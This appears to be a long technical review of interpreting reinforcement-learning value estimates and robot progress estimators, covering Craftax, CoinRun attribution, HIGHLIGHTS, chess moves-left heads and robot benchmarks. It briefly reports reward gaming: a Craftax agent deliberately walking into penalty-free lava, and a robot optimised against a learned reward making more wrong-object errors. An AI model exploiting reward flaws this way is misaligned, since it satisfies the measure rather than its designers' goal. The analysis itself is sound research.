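The agent died by walking into lava in 69.0% of the evaluation episodes. It did so in 78.0% of episodes where it had collected a diamond and 64.2% of the others. Naderi and colleagues argue that the agent does this deliberately. Once few rewards remain, carrying on mostly means losing health, which reduces its reward, whereas lava in their version of the game ends the episode without a penalty. They call states with a negative value estimate "depressed states", but their argument depends only on the expected rewards.

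If the agent loses a health point at step D and regains it at step U, the discounted effect is

−0.1·γ^(D−1) + 0.1·γ^(U−1)

This is negative whenever U is later than D. In the code that Hafner (2021) published for the original game, a player whose needs are met regains a health point after 26 steps. Losing a point and regaining it 26 steps later lowers the discounted return by 0.1 − 0.077, or 0.023. Losing and regaining two points lowers it by about as much as a diamond certain to be collected 310 steps later would raise it.

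Starvation carries a larger penalty. Once food, water or energy has run out, the player loses a health point about every 16 steps. Losing all nine points from full health lowers the discounted return by about 0.44. If lava carries no penalty, an agent that expects to starve gains 0.44 by walking into it. Ending the episode can therefore maximise discounted reward even when the agent could still find a diamond, because that distant reward is so heavily discounted.

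This incentive depends on how the software handles lava. In Hafner's code, lava sets the player's health to zero and the penalty for lost health still applies, so stepping into lava at full health gives a reward of −0.9 at once. Starving loses the same nine points gradually, so it always reduces the discounted return less, and the behaviour might not appear in the original game. Matthews and colleagues list differences from Crafter in creatures and world generation, but don't mention lava.

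Naderi and colleagues also looked at the states immediately before the agent entered lava. The critic's estimate was negative in 71.8% of them. Food, water or energy was at 2 or below in 99.2%, and the agent had full health in 57.2%. The low levels are the best evidence that these deaths aren't accidents. Accidents could happen at any time, so they are unlikely to explain this pattern unless the agent's levels are nearly always that low late in the game.

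The negative estimates are harder to interpret because the study gives no base rate. The estimate is close to zero for most of an episode, so small errors could make it negative in a large share of late states. A figure of 71.8% before lava would be striking if 5% of late states had negative estimates, but would mean little if 60% did. The most useful comparison would be with states in which the agent stood next to lava with the same food, water and energy levels and walked away.

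The base rate also determines whether an observer could use a negative estimate as a warning. About 6,900 episodes ended in lava, and in about 4,960 of them the estimate was negative on the step before. If 1% of the 9.4 million states in the dataset had negative estimates, one in 19 of those would come just before lava. If 30% did, one in 570 would.

The negative estimates are also puzzling. If the policy were certain to enter lava on its next step, the true value would be zero, because the step carries no penalty and no rewards follow. So either the agent sometimes survives these states and goes on to lose health, or the critic's estimate is too low. Naderi and colleagues don't report how far below zero the estimates were, which would help distinguish these explanations.

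### Does the estimate cause the behaviour?

A PPO agent doesn't use its critic during play, so a negative estimate can't make the frozen agent walk into lava. It can only have shaped the policy earlier, through the TD errors in training. For a step into lava, which earns nothing and ends the episode, that error is

δ = 0 + 0 − V(s) = −V(s)

If the critic's estimate is −0.05, the error is +0.05 and the update makes stepping into lava more likely, whereas a positive estimate makes it less likely. The sign of the estimate could therefore determine whether the agent learns this behaviour. But the rewards contain the same incentive, so a method without a critic, such as REINFORCE, could also learn it, because episodes ending in lava have better returns than episodes ending in starvation.

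To remove the incentive, Naderi and colleagues trained a second agent with an extra penalty of 2 for dying in any way, including in lava, but not for reaching the time limit. If the value estimate is −0.05, the penalty changes the TD error for stepping into lava from +0.05 to −1.95. The second agent no longer ended its episodes in lava, and it collected diamonds and ate plants significantly more often.

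The experiment is good evidence that the reward scheme causes the behaviour. It doesn't isolate the critic's role, because changing the reward changes the returns, the critic and the policy together. The penalty also applies to starvation, so the agent has a stronger reason to eat and drink, and an agent that lives longer has more time to find diamonds. To test the critic's role, researchers could keep the rewards fixed and slightly raise the critic's estimates for states near lava during training. If the agent then learned to avoid lava, the estimates would have been a cause.

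### States the agent would never meet

Edits can create situations that don't occur in the game. For example, an agent can't get deep into a mine with an empty inventory, because it needs a pickaxe to dig. The critic never trained on such a state, so its estimate there is an extrapolation that may not follow any rule. Replacing a diamond with stone creates a more ordinary state, but the agent can mine stone too, so the substitute isn't neutral. Naderi and colleagues acknowledge this in their account of the diamond and iron tests.

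The inventory swap changes what the agent sees but not the game's hidden list of achievements already earned. If a late-game agent really lost its tools, it would be worse off, because making them again would earn no reward. But the critic's estimate rises when the tools are removed from the observation, because agents with few tools usually have many rewards ahead of them. The estimate therefore reflects what usually follows states that look like the edited one, not what would happen if the change were real.

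The method also fails on stone. The critic usually gives a state with stone and a wood pickaxe a lower value than the same state without the pickaxe, although one would expect the reverse because an agent needs the pickaxe to mine stone. Naderi and colleagues attribute this to the inventory's strong influence and say that targeted edits are hard to design for such a common resource.

The critic's ranking may even be right. Suppose the agent has collected neither reward yet and has wood and a table nearby. With the pickaxe in hand, it can mine the stone at once for a reward of 1. Without the pickaxe, it might make one in five steps and mine the stone one step later, for a discounted total of 0.95 + 0.94 = 1.89. The researchers removed such cases from the diamond and iron tests. A failed ordering can therefore mean that the critic hasn't learned the rule, that another feature outweighs it,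 or that the expected ordering is wrong. This ambiguity matters for their proposal to use such edits as a safety audit for features that an agent overweights.

Continuing play from the edited states would help settle which ranking is right. *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* (2026) uses this approach in a harder version of the game. Instead of fitting a value function, it measures the value of a decision by restarting from a saved snapshot, playing on with and without it, and comparing the results. Its worked example shows why resources matter. A subgoal that succeeds 80% of the time and leaves the agent well supplied, with a later value of 0.5, is worth 0.40 overall, while one that succeeds 90% of the time but leaves the agent depleted, with a later value of 0.2, is worth 0.18.

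The same procedure would suit Craftax-Classic, because its program holds the whole game state in a single object, as Matthews and colleagues note. A researcher could edit that object, including the hidden list of achievements, and compare the average return with the critic's estimate. The expected orderings, by contrast, check the critic only against the researchers' judgement.

### One agent and two training lengths

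All the success rates come from one agent, trained with one random seed. The confidence intervals reflect the number of episodes, not how much results might vary between agents. This is a concern for the lava result because PPO can learn different behaviour in different runs, as it did in Pardo and colleagues' queue of cars. The agent with the death penalty used the same seed as the first, so that comparison also rests on one pair of runs.

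The training length is uncertain too. Naderi and colleagues describe a run of 100 billion steps in their method, but their table of settings and their conclusion give 10 billion. The longer run seems more likely because the published success rates continue to 100 billion steps. The conclusion is probably referring to the checkpoint used in the experiments, which was saved at about 10 billion steps.

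The difference affects the comparison with the penalty agent because the learning rate falls steadily to zero over the whole run. After 10 billion of 100 billion steps, it would still be at 90% of its starting value, whereas the penalty agent trained for only 10 billion steps and finished with a rate near zero. Matthews and colleagues saw their own agents' rewards rise faster towards the end of training, in runs of both 1 billion and 10 billion steps, and attribute this to the learning-rate schedule. If Naderi and colleagues compared the penalty agent with the 10-billion-step checkpoint, the schedule could also explain part of the penalty agent's gain on diamonds and plants.

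They chose the checkpoint because they judged that improvement slows after it. However, between 10 billion and 100 billion steps, the share of episodes in which the agent ate a plant rose from 20.3% to 52.8%, and the share in which it collected a diamond rose from 30.5% to 41.7%. A critic from the end of training might give different results, particularly for late-game states, where the agent would have more reason to expect further rewards.

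According to the conclusion, the critic also learned that coal requires a stone pickaxe. "Coal" is probably a mistake for "iron", because coal requires only a wood pickaxe in Hafner's code and the study describes no test with coal.

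## Using value estimates to explain an agent's failures

A counterfactual edit tests a feature that a researcher has already chosen, such as a diamond or a pickaxe. Attribution instead divides one value estimate among the activations that produced it, so an observer can search for the cause of a sudden drop without a hypothesis in mind. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), who also compared CoinRun agents trained on 100 to 100,000 levels, built an early attribution tool for CoinRun in *Understanding RL Vision*.

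The main agent trained with PPO for about 2 billion steps on newly generated levels, so it couldn't memorise their lengths. Its network has no memory and receives a single 64 × 64 pixel image, with the agent's speed drawn in one corner. The actor and critic share every layer except the last, which outputs one value and a score for each of nine actions. The only reward is a fixed bonus for collecting the coin, and γ is 0.999, so the value divided by the bonus estimates the discounted probability of completing the level.

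### From a value estimate to objects on the screen

The image passes through five convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, and then through layers that combine them. Hilton and colleagues applied attribution to the third convolutional layer because they found features much harder to interpret in the other layers. The third layer mostly locates objects, and each of its 32 channels responds to some pattern wherever it appears in the image. The researchers had simplified the network beforehand to make it easier to interpret, and using five convolutional layers instead of twelve seemed to concentrate the object detectors in one layer. The method may therefore work less well on a standard network.

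They used integrated gradients to measure how much each activation contributes. If a is the layer's activations for one image and F is the part of the network that turns them into a value, the contributions are

attribution = a ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(α·a) dα

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The method scales all the activations up together from zero to their actual level and averages the slope of F along the way. Using only the slope at the end can go wrong. Suppose an activation of 1 for a buzzsaw lowers the value by 0.1, and any further activation changes nothing. At an activation of 2 the slope is zero, so slope times activation gives the buzzsaw no influence. The average slope along the path is −0.05, which multiplied by 2 gives the correct −0.1.

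The contributions add up to F(a) − F(0), the difference between the estimate and the value the network would output if every activation in the layer were zero. No real game image corresponds to an all-zero layer, so the baseline is a convention. Hilton and colleagues found that F(0) was of the same order as the average estimate.

Attribution gives a number for each of the 32 channels at every position, which is too much to look at. The researchers reduced these numbers with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of non-negative numbers by adding together a few fixed patterns in varying amounts. Each row of the table is one position in one image, and each column is a channel. Attributions can be negative, so the researchers put the positive and negative parts in separate rows. They factorised attributions from a few thousand images instead of activations, so channels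 that respond strongly but hardly affect the value drop out. Each resulting pattern consisted almost entirely of one channel, so the factorisation mainly selected the channels that mattered.

The researchers named the patterns by looking at the image patches that activated each one most. One set of four patterns consisted of buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and enemies or the agent moving right. The researchers' interface overlays these patterns in colour on each frame of a run, showing positive and negative contributions separately, next to the value curve and the agent's actions.

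When the value drops, such a display can help to show whether the cause is a detour or a danger. If most of the drop is attributed to the buzzsaw group, the network has responded to a danger. Attribution to visible objects can't directly show how many steps remain.

The sign of a feature's contribution can be misleading. In one frame, the buzzsaw group had positive and negative contributions at neighbouring positions. Hilton and colleagues suspect that this happens because some features usually appear together. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, so if the value should rise by 2% there, the network could add 1% for each, or 3% for the coin and −1% for the wall. The value estimates would be almost the same, but in the second case the wall's negative contribution would suggest that walls are bad for the agent.

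### Searching for unusual advantages

Most frames of a run are unremarkable. To find the interesting ones, the researchers computed the generalized advantage estimate at every step, with γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.95, and looked for unusually high or low results. Such a result means either that something unexpected happened or that the critic's estimates were wrong.

The interface revealed a couple of cases in which the network responded to an object that wasn't there. In one, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background happened to be next to a wall, and the network treated it as a coin, raising the value estimate from 95% to 98% for a single step.

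| | Two steps before | One step before | Frame with the shape | One step after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value estimate | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| TD error | 0 | +0.029 | −0.031 | 0 |
| Advantage | −0.0003 | −0.0004 | −0.031 | 0 |

The TD error one step before the shape appears is 0.999 × 0.98 − 0.95, or +0.029, because the next frame looks better than expected. In the frame with the shape it is 0.999 × 0.95 − 0.98, or −0.031, because the apparent coin is gone a step later. The advantage adds later errors with a weight of γλ = 0.949 per step, so the two errors almost cancel at the earlier step. The search therefore flags only the frame with the shape and makes the action taken there look like a mistake, although the agent did nothing wrong.

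In the other case, the agent was grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background, and the network misidentified it as a buzzsaw. The value dropped from 94% to 85% for one step. Under the same assumptions, the advantage in that frame is +0.089, so whatever the agent did looks like an excellent move. A real buzzsaw was also in view, but the misidentified agent had a larger effect according to the attribution. Attribution was less clear in this frame than usual because most features had large positive and negative contributions, and a significant part of the total lay outside the named groups.

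A lasting setback gives a different pattern. If the value falls from 94% to 85% and stays there, the advantage is −0.091 at the step before the fall and still about half that 13 steps earlier, because no later rise offsets the fall. An observer can use this difference to tell a one-frame error from a real loss, but may have to look a dozen steps after a flagged action to find what went wrong.

The search can miss persistent errors in the value estimates because it detects only changes in the critic's predictions that the rewards don't justify. If the yellow-brown shape stayed in view for 50 steps, the advantage would be unusual only around the steps where it appeared and disappeared. If it were visible throughout the level, the estimates could be consistently 3 points too high without any large TD error.

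According to Hilton and colleagues, both misperceptions were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour. But the actor receives the same activations as the critic, so a false buzzsaw that lasted longer could well have changed the agent's actions as well as the value estimate.

### Three failures, step by step

The agent failed fewer than one level in a hundred. Hilton and colleagues went through some of these failures frame by frame and describe three:

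- In mid-air, the agent moved too far to the right while a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw from view. The buzzsaw reappeared too late for the agent to avoid it.
- The agent pressed "down" to delay a jump. The same button makes it step off a box, and it dropped onto an enemy.
- A platform where the agent was going to land moved below the edge of the screen. The agent then didn't move far enough to the right to reach it.

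The hidden buzzsaw and the vanished platform both led to failures because an agent without memory loses all information about an object when it leaves the image. The critic's estimate for such a frame may even be the best that its input allows. Attribution can show that the buzzsaw had stopped contributing, but an observer needs the earlier frames to know that it was still there. Hilton and colleagues add that an unlucky draw from the policy's action probabilities often contributes to failures.

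The fall from the box shows that a value estimate may reveal little about an action. Attribution can show that the enemy below lowers the value, but not why the policy selected "down". Attribution works for any network output, including the nine action scores, but the researchers focused on the value.

The researchers describe these examples as cherry-picked. They say they could usually understand the failures they explored, but don't report how many they examined or how many they couldn't explain. They also didn't test the explanations individually. One way to test the explanation of the first accident would be to restart the game just before it, draw the buzzsaw in front of the enemy, and see whether the agent survives.

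### Editing the weights to test a feature

Hilton and colleagues did test whether the features they had named affect behaviour. If v is the direction in the layer's 32 channels that corresponds to buzzsaws, the matrix

P = I − v·vᵀ/‖v‖²

removes that direction from any set of activations and leaves the rest unchanged. They multiplied the weights of the next layer by P, so that no later layer could receive the buzzsaw signal. Because each direction was almost a single channel, this was close to deleting that channel's outgoing weights. They did the same for enemies moving left, then ran each network on 10,000 levels and counted failures by the object that the agent hit.

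| Failures due to | Original | Buzzsaw feature removed | Left-moving enemy feature removed | Original, buzzsaws invisible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzsaw | 0.37% | 12.76% | 0.36% | 32.20% |
| Enemy moving left | 0.16% | 0.16% | 4.69% | 0.05% |
| Enemy moving right | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.97% | 0.05% |
| Several or other | 0.08% | 0.05% | 0.07% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made buzzsaw failures about 34 times as common and left other failures almost unchanged. Removing the feature for left-moving enemies also raised the rate of collisions with right-moving ones, from 0.12% to 0.97%. Enemies can turn round, so an enemy that the agent failed to detect may have changed direction before the collision.

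The last column shows that the buzzsaw edit was incomplete. When the researchers made buzzsaws invisible, the unedited agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them, so the edit produced only about 39% of the increase that complete blindness to buzzsaws would. Repeating the edit raised this to at most about 50% before the agent's other abilities suffered. The network must have other ways to detect buzzsaws, so an attribution display can label an object correctly and still omit part of the network's response to it.

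This is the strongest evidence in the study, because it is quantitative and doesn't depend on chosen examples. It confirms that the feature detects buzzsaws and that the agent's actions depend on it. It doesn't directly test the attributions to the value, because the researchers counted failures and didn't report how the edits changed the value estimates. The test also works only because the actor and critic share the edited layer.

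An agent may not pursue an object that raises its value estimate. The attributions show that a visible coin raises the estimate, but CoinRun agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level may run to the end even when the coin is elsewhere.

### Newer attribution tools

Later methods divide an estimate in other ways. The Shapley value of a feature is its average effect on the output over every order in which the features could be revealed. Suppose a critic's estimate is 1 when a diamond is visible and the agent has an iron pickaxe, and 0 otherwise. Whichever feature is revealed second adds 1, so each gets 0.5. A critic that adds 0.5 for each feature has the same Shapley values when both are present. Shapley values for a single state therefore can't be used to distinguish the two critics, but edited copies of the state, like those Naderi and colleagues made, can.

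Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because 20 features have more than a million subsets. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a model to predict the output from any subset of the features. Since the model's input leaves out the other features, it learns the average output over their possible values, which is the quantity used to calculate Shapley values.

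*VRAIL* (Kim, Jang and Han, 2025) instead makes the value function simple enough to read. It fits a linear or quadratic function of the state's features and uses it to adjust the rewards during training. The quadratic version has a weight for each pair of features, so it can represent a case like the diamond and pickaxe. In Taxi, a small game about picking up and delivering a passenger, the method identified having the passenger on board as a subgoal. The weights describe the fitted function, so they explain the agent's own estimates only to the extent that the fit is accurate.

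Some recent tools examine the policy directly, using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as a combination of a few features from a larger set. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also trains the features to reproduce the agent's action scores, so they retain information about its choices. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to robot-control models. It uses 2,048 features, with at most 64 active at once, and searches 500 recorded runs for features associated with success or failure. Neither method needs a critic, and both are better suited than value attribution to explaining actions, though a feature that accompanies failure doesn't necessarily cause it.

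### Choosing which moments to watch

An observer can also use value estimates to decide which parts of a long recording to watch. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select moments in which the choice of action matters most according to the agent's Q-values:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

For the agent that always moves right in the six-cell corridor, this importance is 0.066 in cell 1, 0.154 in cell 3 and 0.19 in cell 5. The best action is the same in every cell, but a wasted move reduces the discounted return more when the reward is closer. With a single reward at the goal, the measure therefore tends to be higher near the end of an episode unless there are dangers earlier.

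HIGHLIGHTS runs the agent for 50 games and keeps the five most important moments, each in a 40-step clip. The clips can all show the same kind of situation, so a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new moment with the most similar one already selected and keeps the more important of the two.

Amir and Amir tested the summaries on three agents that had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes of Ms. Pac-Man and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Participants watched summaries of two agents, chose one to play on their behalf, and earned a bonus if they picked the better one. In the first study, with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were 2.38 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12.09 times as high as with clips from the start of the game. If people chose correctly half the time with random clips, for example, they would choose correctly about 70% of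 the time with HIGHLIGHTS. The opening clips were misleading because the best agent seemed to take more risks early on.

In the second study, with 48 people, the odds ratios compared with random clips were 3.06 for HIGHLIGHTS and 5.15 for HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helped most in distinguishing the two weakest agents. Participants' confidence didn't reliably match their accuracy, perhaps because they couldn't know what a short summary had left out.

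These studies are good evidence that value gaps help people judge which agent is better. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that such work focused mainly on how people perceive an agent's skill, and argues for selecting moments by more than the value gap. The method is weaker for finding the cause of a failure. It computes importance from the agent's own estimates, and Amir and Amir acknowledge that a poor agent may therefore not identify the states that people would consider important. If an agent walks into a hazard because its Q-values are the same for every direction, the gap is zero and the summary omits the fatal step.

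A large gap may also have no visible effect. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) shows people what would have happened after a different action. The paper reports that selecting states by differences in Q-values was unsuitable, because the agents tended so strongly to return to their original path that the two outcomes looked almost identical. The same happens in the corridor, where an agent that steps left from cell 3 is back there one move later.

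A more recent study, *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), summarises the behaviour of PPO-trained agents without using value estimates. It converted 50 episodes of each agent's observations, actions and rewards into text, which a language model then summarised. The study tested these summaries against HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos with 192 participants, using three agents that had to unlock a door. One agent was competent, one could see only nearby cells, and one acted at random. When asked which summary was better for understanding the agent, 75.5% chose the text. But the two kinds of summary did not differ significantly on any of the three questions that asked participants to match a summary to a video of the right agent.

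Some participants liked the text because it explained why the agent acted as it did. However, the language model had no access to the agent's network and could only infer reasons from behaviour, so the participants' preference isn't evidence that those reasons were right.

### Checking importance against real losses

Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, compare quick measures of a moment's importance with its true criticality, which they define as the expected loss of discounted reward if the agent takes n random actions from there and then returns to its policy. To estimate true criticality, they restart the game from the same point many times. This is too slow to do during play, so they do it for about 1,000 sampled moments and relate the results to a quick measure. For an agent trained with a form of Q-learning, that measure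 is the same gap between Q-values that HIGHLIGHTS uses. For an actor-critic agent, it is the gap between the largest and smallest log-probabilities of its actions.

The result is a safety margin, the number of random actions the agent can take before the expected loss exceeds a limit the user chooses, with about 95% confidence. In Beamrider, an Atari shooting game, 47% of the actor-critic agent's losses occurred in the 5% of moments with the smallest margins. An overseer watching only those moments would catch about nine times as many losses as one watching a random 5%, but would still miss 53% of the losses. The 47% figure comes from action probabilities, so it doesn't show that value estimates would do equally well.

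The quick measure wasn't accurate in every game. In Pong, the actor-critic agent averaged between 20 and 21 points out of 21, but its measure seemed to understate the importance of some situations. An agent's measure may therefore still be a poor indicator of danger even when the agent plays well. Safety margins partly compensate by using a cautious estimate of the loss, which sometimes marks safe moments as risky.

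Language-model agents usually have no critic that an observer can run, but researchers can still look for the step with the lowest advantage. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, compute an advantage from two versions of a model, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after:

A(s, a) = β·ln( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) )

Here π is the trained policy, π_ref is the reference policy and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from π_ref. If training has reduced the probability of an action from 8% to 2%, the advantage is −1.39β. The formula is exact only if π is the best policy for the training objective, which outsiders can rarely check.

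Oh and colleagues applied it to Who & When, a benchmark of recorded failures by teams of agents, and predicted that the decisive error was the step with the lowest score. On the runs from hand-built systems, this did nearly as well as a method trained specifically for the task, though the task remained hard for every method. Because the runs were recorded beforehand, a low score means that reinforcement learning made the scoring model less likely to take that step. The score can help an observer find the probable mistake, but it can't explain why the original agent made it.

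## Networks trained to predict how many steps remain

The methods so far try to recover the remaining time from networks trained to predict reward or choose actions. Designers can also train a network to predict the remaining time directly. They record complete episodes, label each moment with the number of steps that followed, and fit the network to those labels. Chess programmers added such an output because their value estimate couldn't distinguish a quick win from a slow one. Robotics researchers use step counts to judge a robot's movements.

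### Moves left in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that learns mostly from games it plays against itself. Its network has a policy output, which suggests moves, and a value output, which estimates the result of the game. The program uses both to search possible continuations.

Leela's training target has no discount factor, so a win counts the same after 30 moves as after 200. The value of a single reward R received after T steps is R·E[γ^T], which doesn't depend on T when γ = 1, so only the chances of each result matter. In a won endgame, every move that keeps the win has almost the same value, so these values do little to favour the quickest one. A contributor to the forum thread *Leela and the curse of not finishing a won match cleanly* points out that Leela would learn to checkmate sooner if a win earned 1 point after 100 moves, 1.1 after 90 and 1.2 after 80.

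Users' informal impressions differ on how much this matters. One post in *Endgame analysis*, another forum thread, reports that Leela doesn't look for the best of several winning moves and can throw the win away. In the mailing-list thread *Does someone have any ideas how to improve the endgame play?* (2020), Dietrich Kappe writes that Leela's endgame results were already quite good and that the problem was aesthetic.

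Haque (2021) describes two outputs that Leela's developers added. The first, the moves-left head, predicts how many plies (moves by either player) remain in the game. Kappe mentions it as a way to steer the program towards quicker results. If two moves each win 98% of the time but lead to predicted endings 30 and 90 plies away, the program can choose the quicker one. The second output gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. This distinguishes a certain draw from equal chances of winning and losing, which both have a value of 0.

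The moves-left head learns from recorded games, so its predictions reflect the play in those games. According to Haque, Leela's T networks train on their own games, while its stronger J networks train on the T networks' games. A moves-left head trained on the T networks' games would learn how long T networks take to finish, even if a J network could win sooner.

### Counting down to success on a robot

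Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence. It takes camera images and an instruction, such as a request for an espresso, and outputs arm movements. Their training method, RECAP, uses a separate value network to judge which recorded movements helped. People label each episode as a success or a failure, and the reward at each step is

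- 0 on the last step of a successful episode,
- −C_fail, a large penalty, on the last step of a failed one,
- −1 on every other step.

There is no discounting, so the value on a successful run is minus the number of steps until success. Tasks differ greatly in length, so the researchers divide by the length of each task's longest episode, which puts the values between −1 and 0. If that episode lasted 10,000 steps, a value of −0.3 would mean that 3,000 steps remain, or one minute for a robot controlled 50 times a second. An observer needs to know the task's maximum length to convert a value into time.

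The penalty for failure makes the estimate ambiguous again. Suppose failure counts as −1, and a successful run needs another 2,000 of 10,000 steps. With a 10% risk of failure, the average value is 0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.1 × (−1) = −0.28, the same as for a run certain to succeed in 2,800 steps. However, the network outputs a probability for each of 201 possible values, and the estimate is their weighted average. An observer who examined the probabilities could see a small peak near −1 and a larger one near −0.2, and so distinguish risk from delay.

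To judge a movement, the researchers compare the estimates before and after the next 50 steps. Measured in steps, the advantage is

A = −50 + V(50 steps later) − V(now)

If the estimated time left falls from 3,000 to 2,900 steps over 50 steps, the advantage is +50, because the robot made 100 steps' worth of progress in that time. If the estimate falls only to 2,980, the advantage is −30.

RECAP labels each movement as positive or negative, using a threshold for each task. During fine-tuning, the researchers usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the movements in the robot's own runs were positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they chose about 10%, because training on good demonstrations had produced reliable but slow folding. Human corrections always receive a positive label.

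The policy trains on all the recorded movements, good and bad, with the label as an extra text input. When the robot works on its own, the policy receives the positive label, so it produces movements like those the value network rated highly. The value network influences the behaviour only through these training labels.

### Value curves and gains in success

On a run that goes as expected, the value should rise in a straight line to 0. A flat stretch means that time is passing without progress, and a drop means a setback or a higher risk of failure. Amin and colleagues plot the values for a successful folding run, a failed manipulation run and five other tasks, including making espresso and assembling boxes. The value drops at visible mistakes, rises during quick progress and sometimes oscillates. They conclude that the network correctly identifies mistakes and the speed of progress. The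 plots are illustrations and don't measure the error in the predicted number of steps.

After training on its own runs, the robot more than doubled its successes per hour and cut its failure rate by about half on espresso and on a varied laundry task, which was tested with button-up shirts. Its success rate was above 90% on every task except the varied laundry.

| Task | Robot data | Result |
|---|---|---|
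| T-shirts and shorts | Two rounds of 300 runs, without human corrections | Success above 90% after one round, 50% more successes per hour after two |
| Assembling boxes | Two rounds of 600 autonomous runs and 360 with human corrections | Successes per hour fell after one round, then reached twice the starting rate |
| T-shirt that must have its collar facing up | Two rounds of 600 runs | 97% success |

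These gains combine the effects of more data, human corrections and the value labels. The T-shirts and shorts result is the best evidence that the labels help, because those runs came from the robot alone, and a policy that copied its own runs without labels would probably not have improved much. The gains don't show that the step counts are accurate, because a constant error cancels out of the advantage, and another training method that used advantages from the same value function produced much slower robots.

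Most failures in box assembly happened because the robot reached the 600-second time limit. The paper lists no clock among the value network's inputs. A half-built box may look the same after 200 seconds as after 590, in which case the network would give both the same value, even though success is still likely at 200 seconds and almost impossible at 590.

### Progress estimates from video

Other researchers estimate progress from video, sometimes without training a network for the task. In 2024, Ma and colleagues introduced Generative Value Learning (GVL), which uses a general vision-language model to estimate how complete a task is in each frame of a video. GVL shuffles the frames so that the model can't just give each frame a higher estimate than the last.

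GVL's usual score is the correlation between its estimates and the true order of the frames. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, note that this assumes progress always increases with time. If a robot drops a bottle and picks it up again, an estimator that correctly lowers its estimate when the bottle drops scores worse than one that only tracks elapsed time.

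Later estimators predict time explicitly. The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes RynnValue, which predicts the number of seconds until a task is complete. It learns from the timestamps of recordings, so its target depends on the robot's speed and pauses as well as the state of the task. During training, frames are sampled at random intervals and shuffled to keep the network from inferring the time from a frame's position in the video.

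Successful demonstrations also contain few setbacks to learn from. Two earlier methods, ReWiND and SARM, play parts of recordings backwards to create examples in which progress falls. But a bottle slipping from a gripper doesn't look like a reversed recording of a pickup.

Wang and colleagues collected 3,156 episodes of robots handling parcels or scanning and storing medicine bottles, and labelled the stages of each task and the frames containing errors. Their progress target rises steadily through each stage, falls during an error, and then rises again until the stage ends. If a stage takes progress from 0.2 to 0.6 over 100 frames, and an error begins at frame 50 and lasts 20 frames, the target reaches 0.4, falls to 0.32, and then rises more than twice as fast as before to reach 0.6 on time. The size of the fall depends on how long the error lasts, not how serious it is, so briefly dropping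 and ruining a parcel lowers the target less than a slow, harmless fumble.

The REMORA estimator keeps a memory of earlier frames because different stages can look alike. It outputs a probability for each of 201 levels of progress. If the picture fits both 0.3 and 0.7, averaging would give 0.5, which matches neither, so REMORA chooses whichever likely level is closest to its previous estimate.

On the bottle task, this rule had an average error of 3.3% of the full scale, compared with 6.0% for the median of the same probabilities. SARM, trained on the same targets, had an error of 3.5% and ordered the moments of an episode slightly better than REMORA. On parcels, the errors were 1.1% for REMORA and 1.8% for SARM, but only one of the 196 test episodes contained a mistake. Every episode in the dataset ends in success, so these results don't show how either estimator would handle a run that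 ends in failure.

### Tests on failed runs

Liang and colleagues built a benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, from 1,117 videos of real robots whose failures arose naturally. Annotators marked when the robot met each condition of a task and when a condition stopped holding. The benchmark tests whether an estimator's output moves in the right direction from one second to the next. The 27 estimators include RynnValue, GVL, VLAC-Cut (a model that diagnoses setbacks) and general models such as GPT-6.1 Sol. The researchers showed the general models either pairs of images or a whole sequence.

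| Estimator | Falls detected | Predicted falls that were real | Directions correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| RynnValue, 4 billion parameters | 50.7% | 15.3% | 66.0% |
| GVL, using Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42.2% | 16.7% | 70.0% |
| VLAC-Cut | 26.8% | 27.6% | 85.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, image pairs | 35.5% | 32.6% | 86.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, whole sequence | 24.4% | 73.6% | 56.3% |
| Always answering "rising" | 0% | none predicted | about 90% |

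The last row follows from the published figures, which imply that only about a tenth of the scored changes are falls, so an estimator can look accurate while missing most setbacks. Liang and colleagues conclude that none of the 27 estimators tracks setbacks reliably.

The test is hard for an estimator of remaining time because a correct countdown falls by only one second each second, so an error slightly larger than that can reverse its direction. The figures imply that RynnValue's estimate of the time left moved the wrong way in about 30% of the seconds in which the task advanced. Reading remaining steps from a critic with γ close to 1 has the same problem, because each step changes the value very little.

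For the strongest models, the run with the highest final score was the most complete run of its task in at least three quarters of cases, compared with less than half for a run chosen at random. An observer could use such a model to sort finished runs, but its second-by-second estimates would be much less reliable.

The estimators were also poor at detecting mistakes that look like progress. General models detected dropped objects fairly well, but they were hardly better than their own base rate at detecting that a robot had put an object in the wrong place. This can matter when the estimate is used as a training signal. In CriticHack, an experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, optimising a robot against a fixed learned reward increased both its success rate and its wrong-object failures.

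When the camera didn't show the task at all, most of the models that compared image pairs still reported progress, and none of the tested interfaces let a model report that the evidence was insufficient. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) includes this option in its test. A model sees a demonstration of a task and one image taken partway through the task's execution, and must estimate the percentage completed or answer "N/A" if the two don't match.

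### A separate prediction for each coming step

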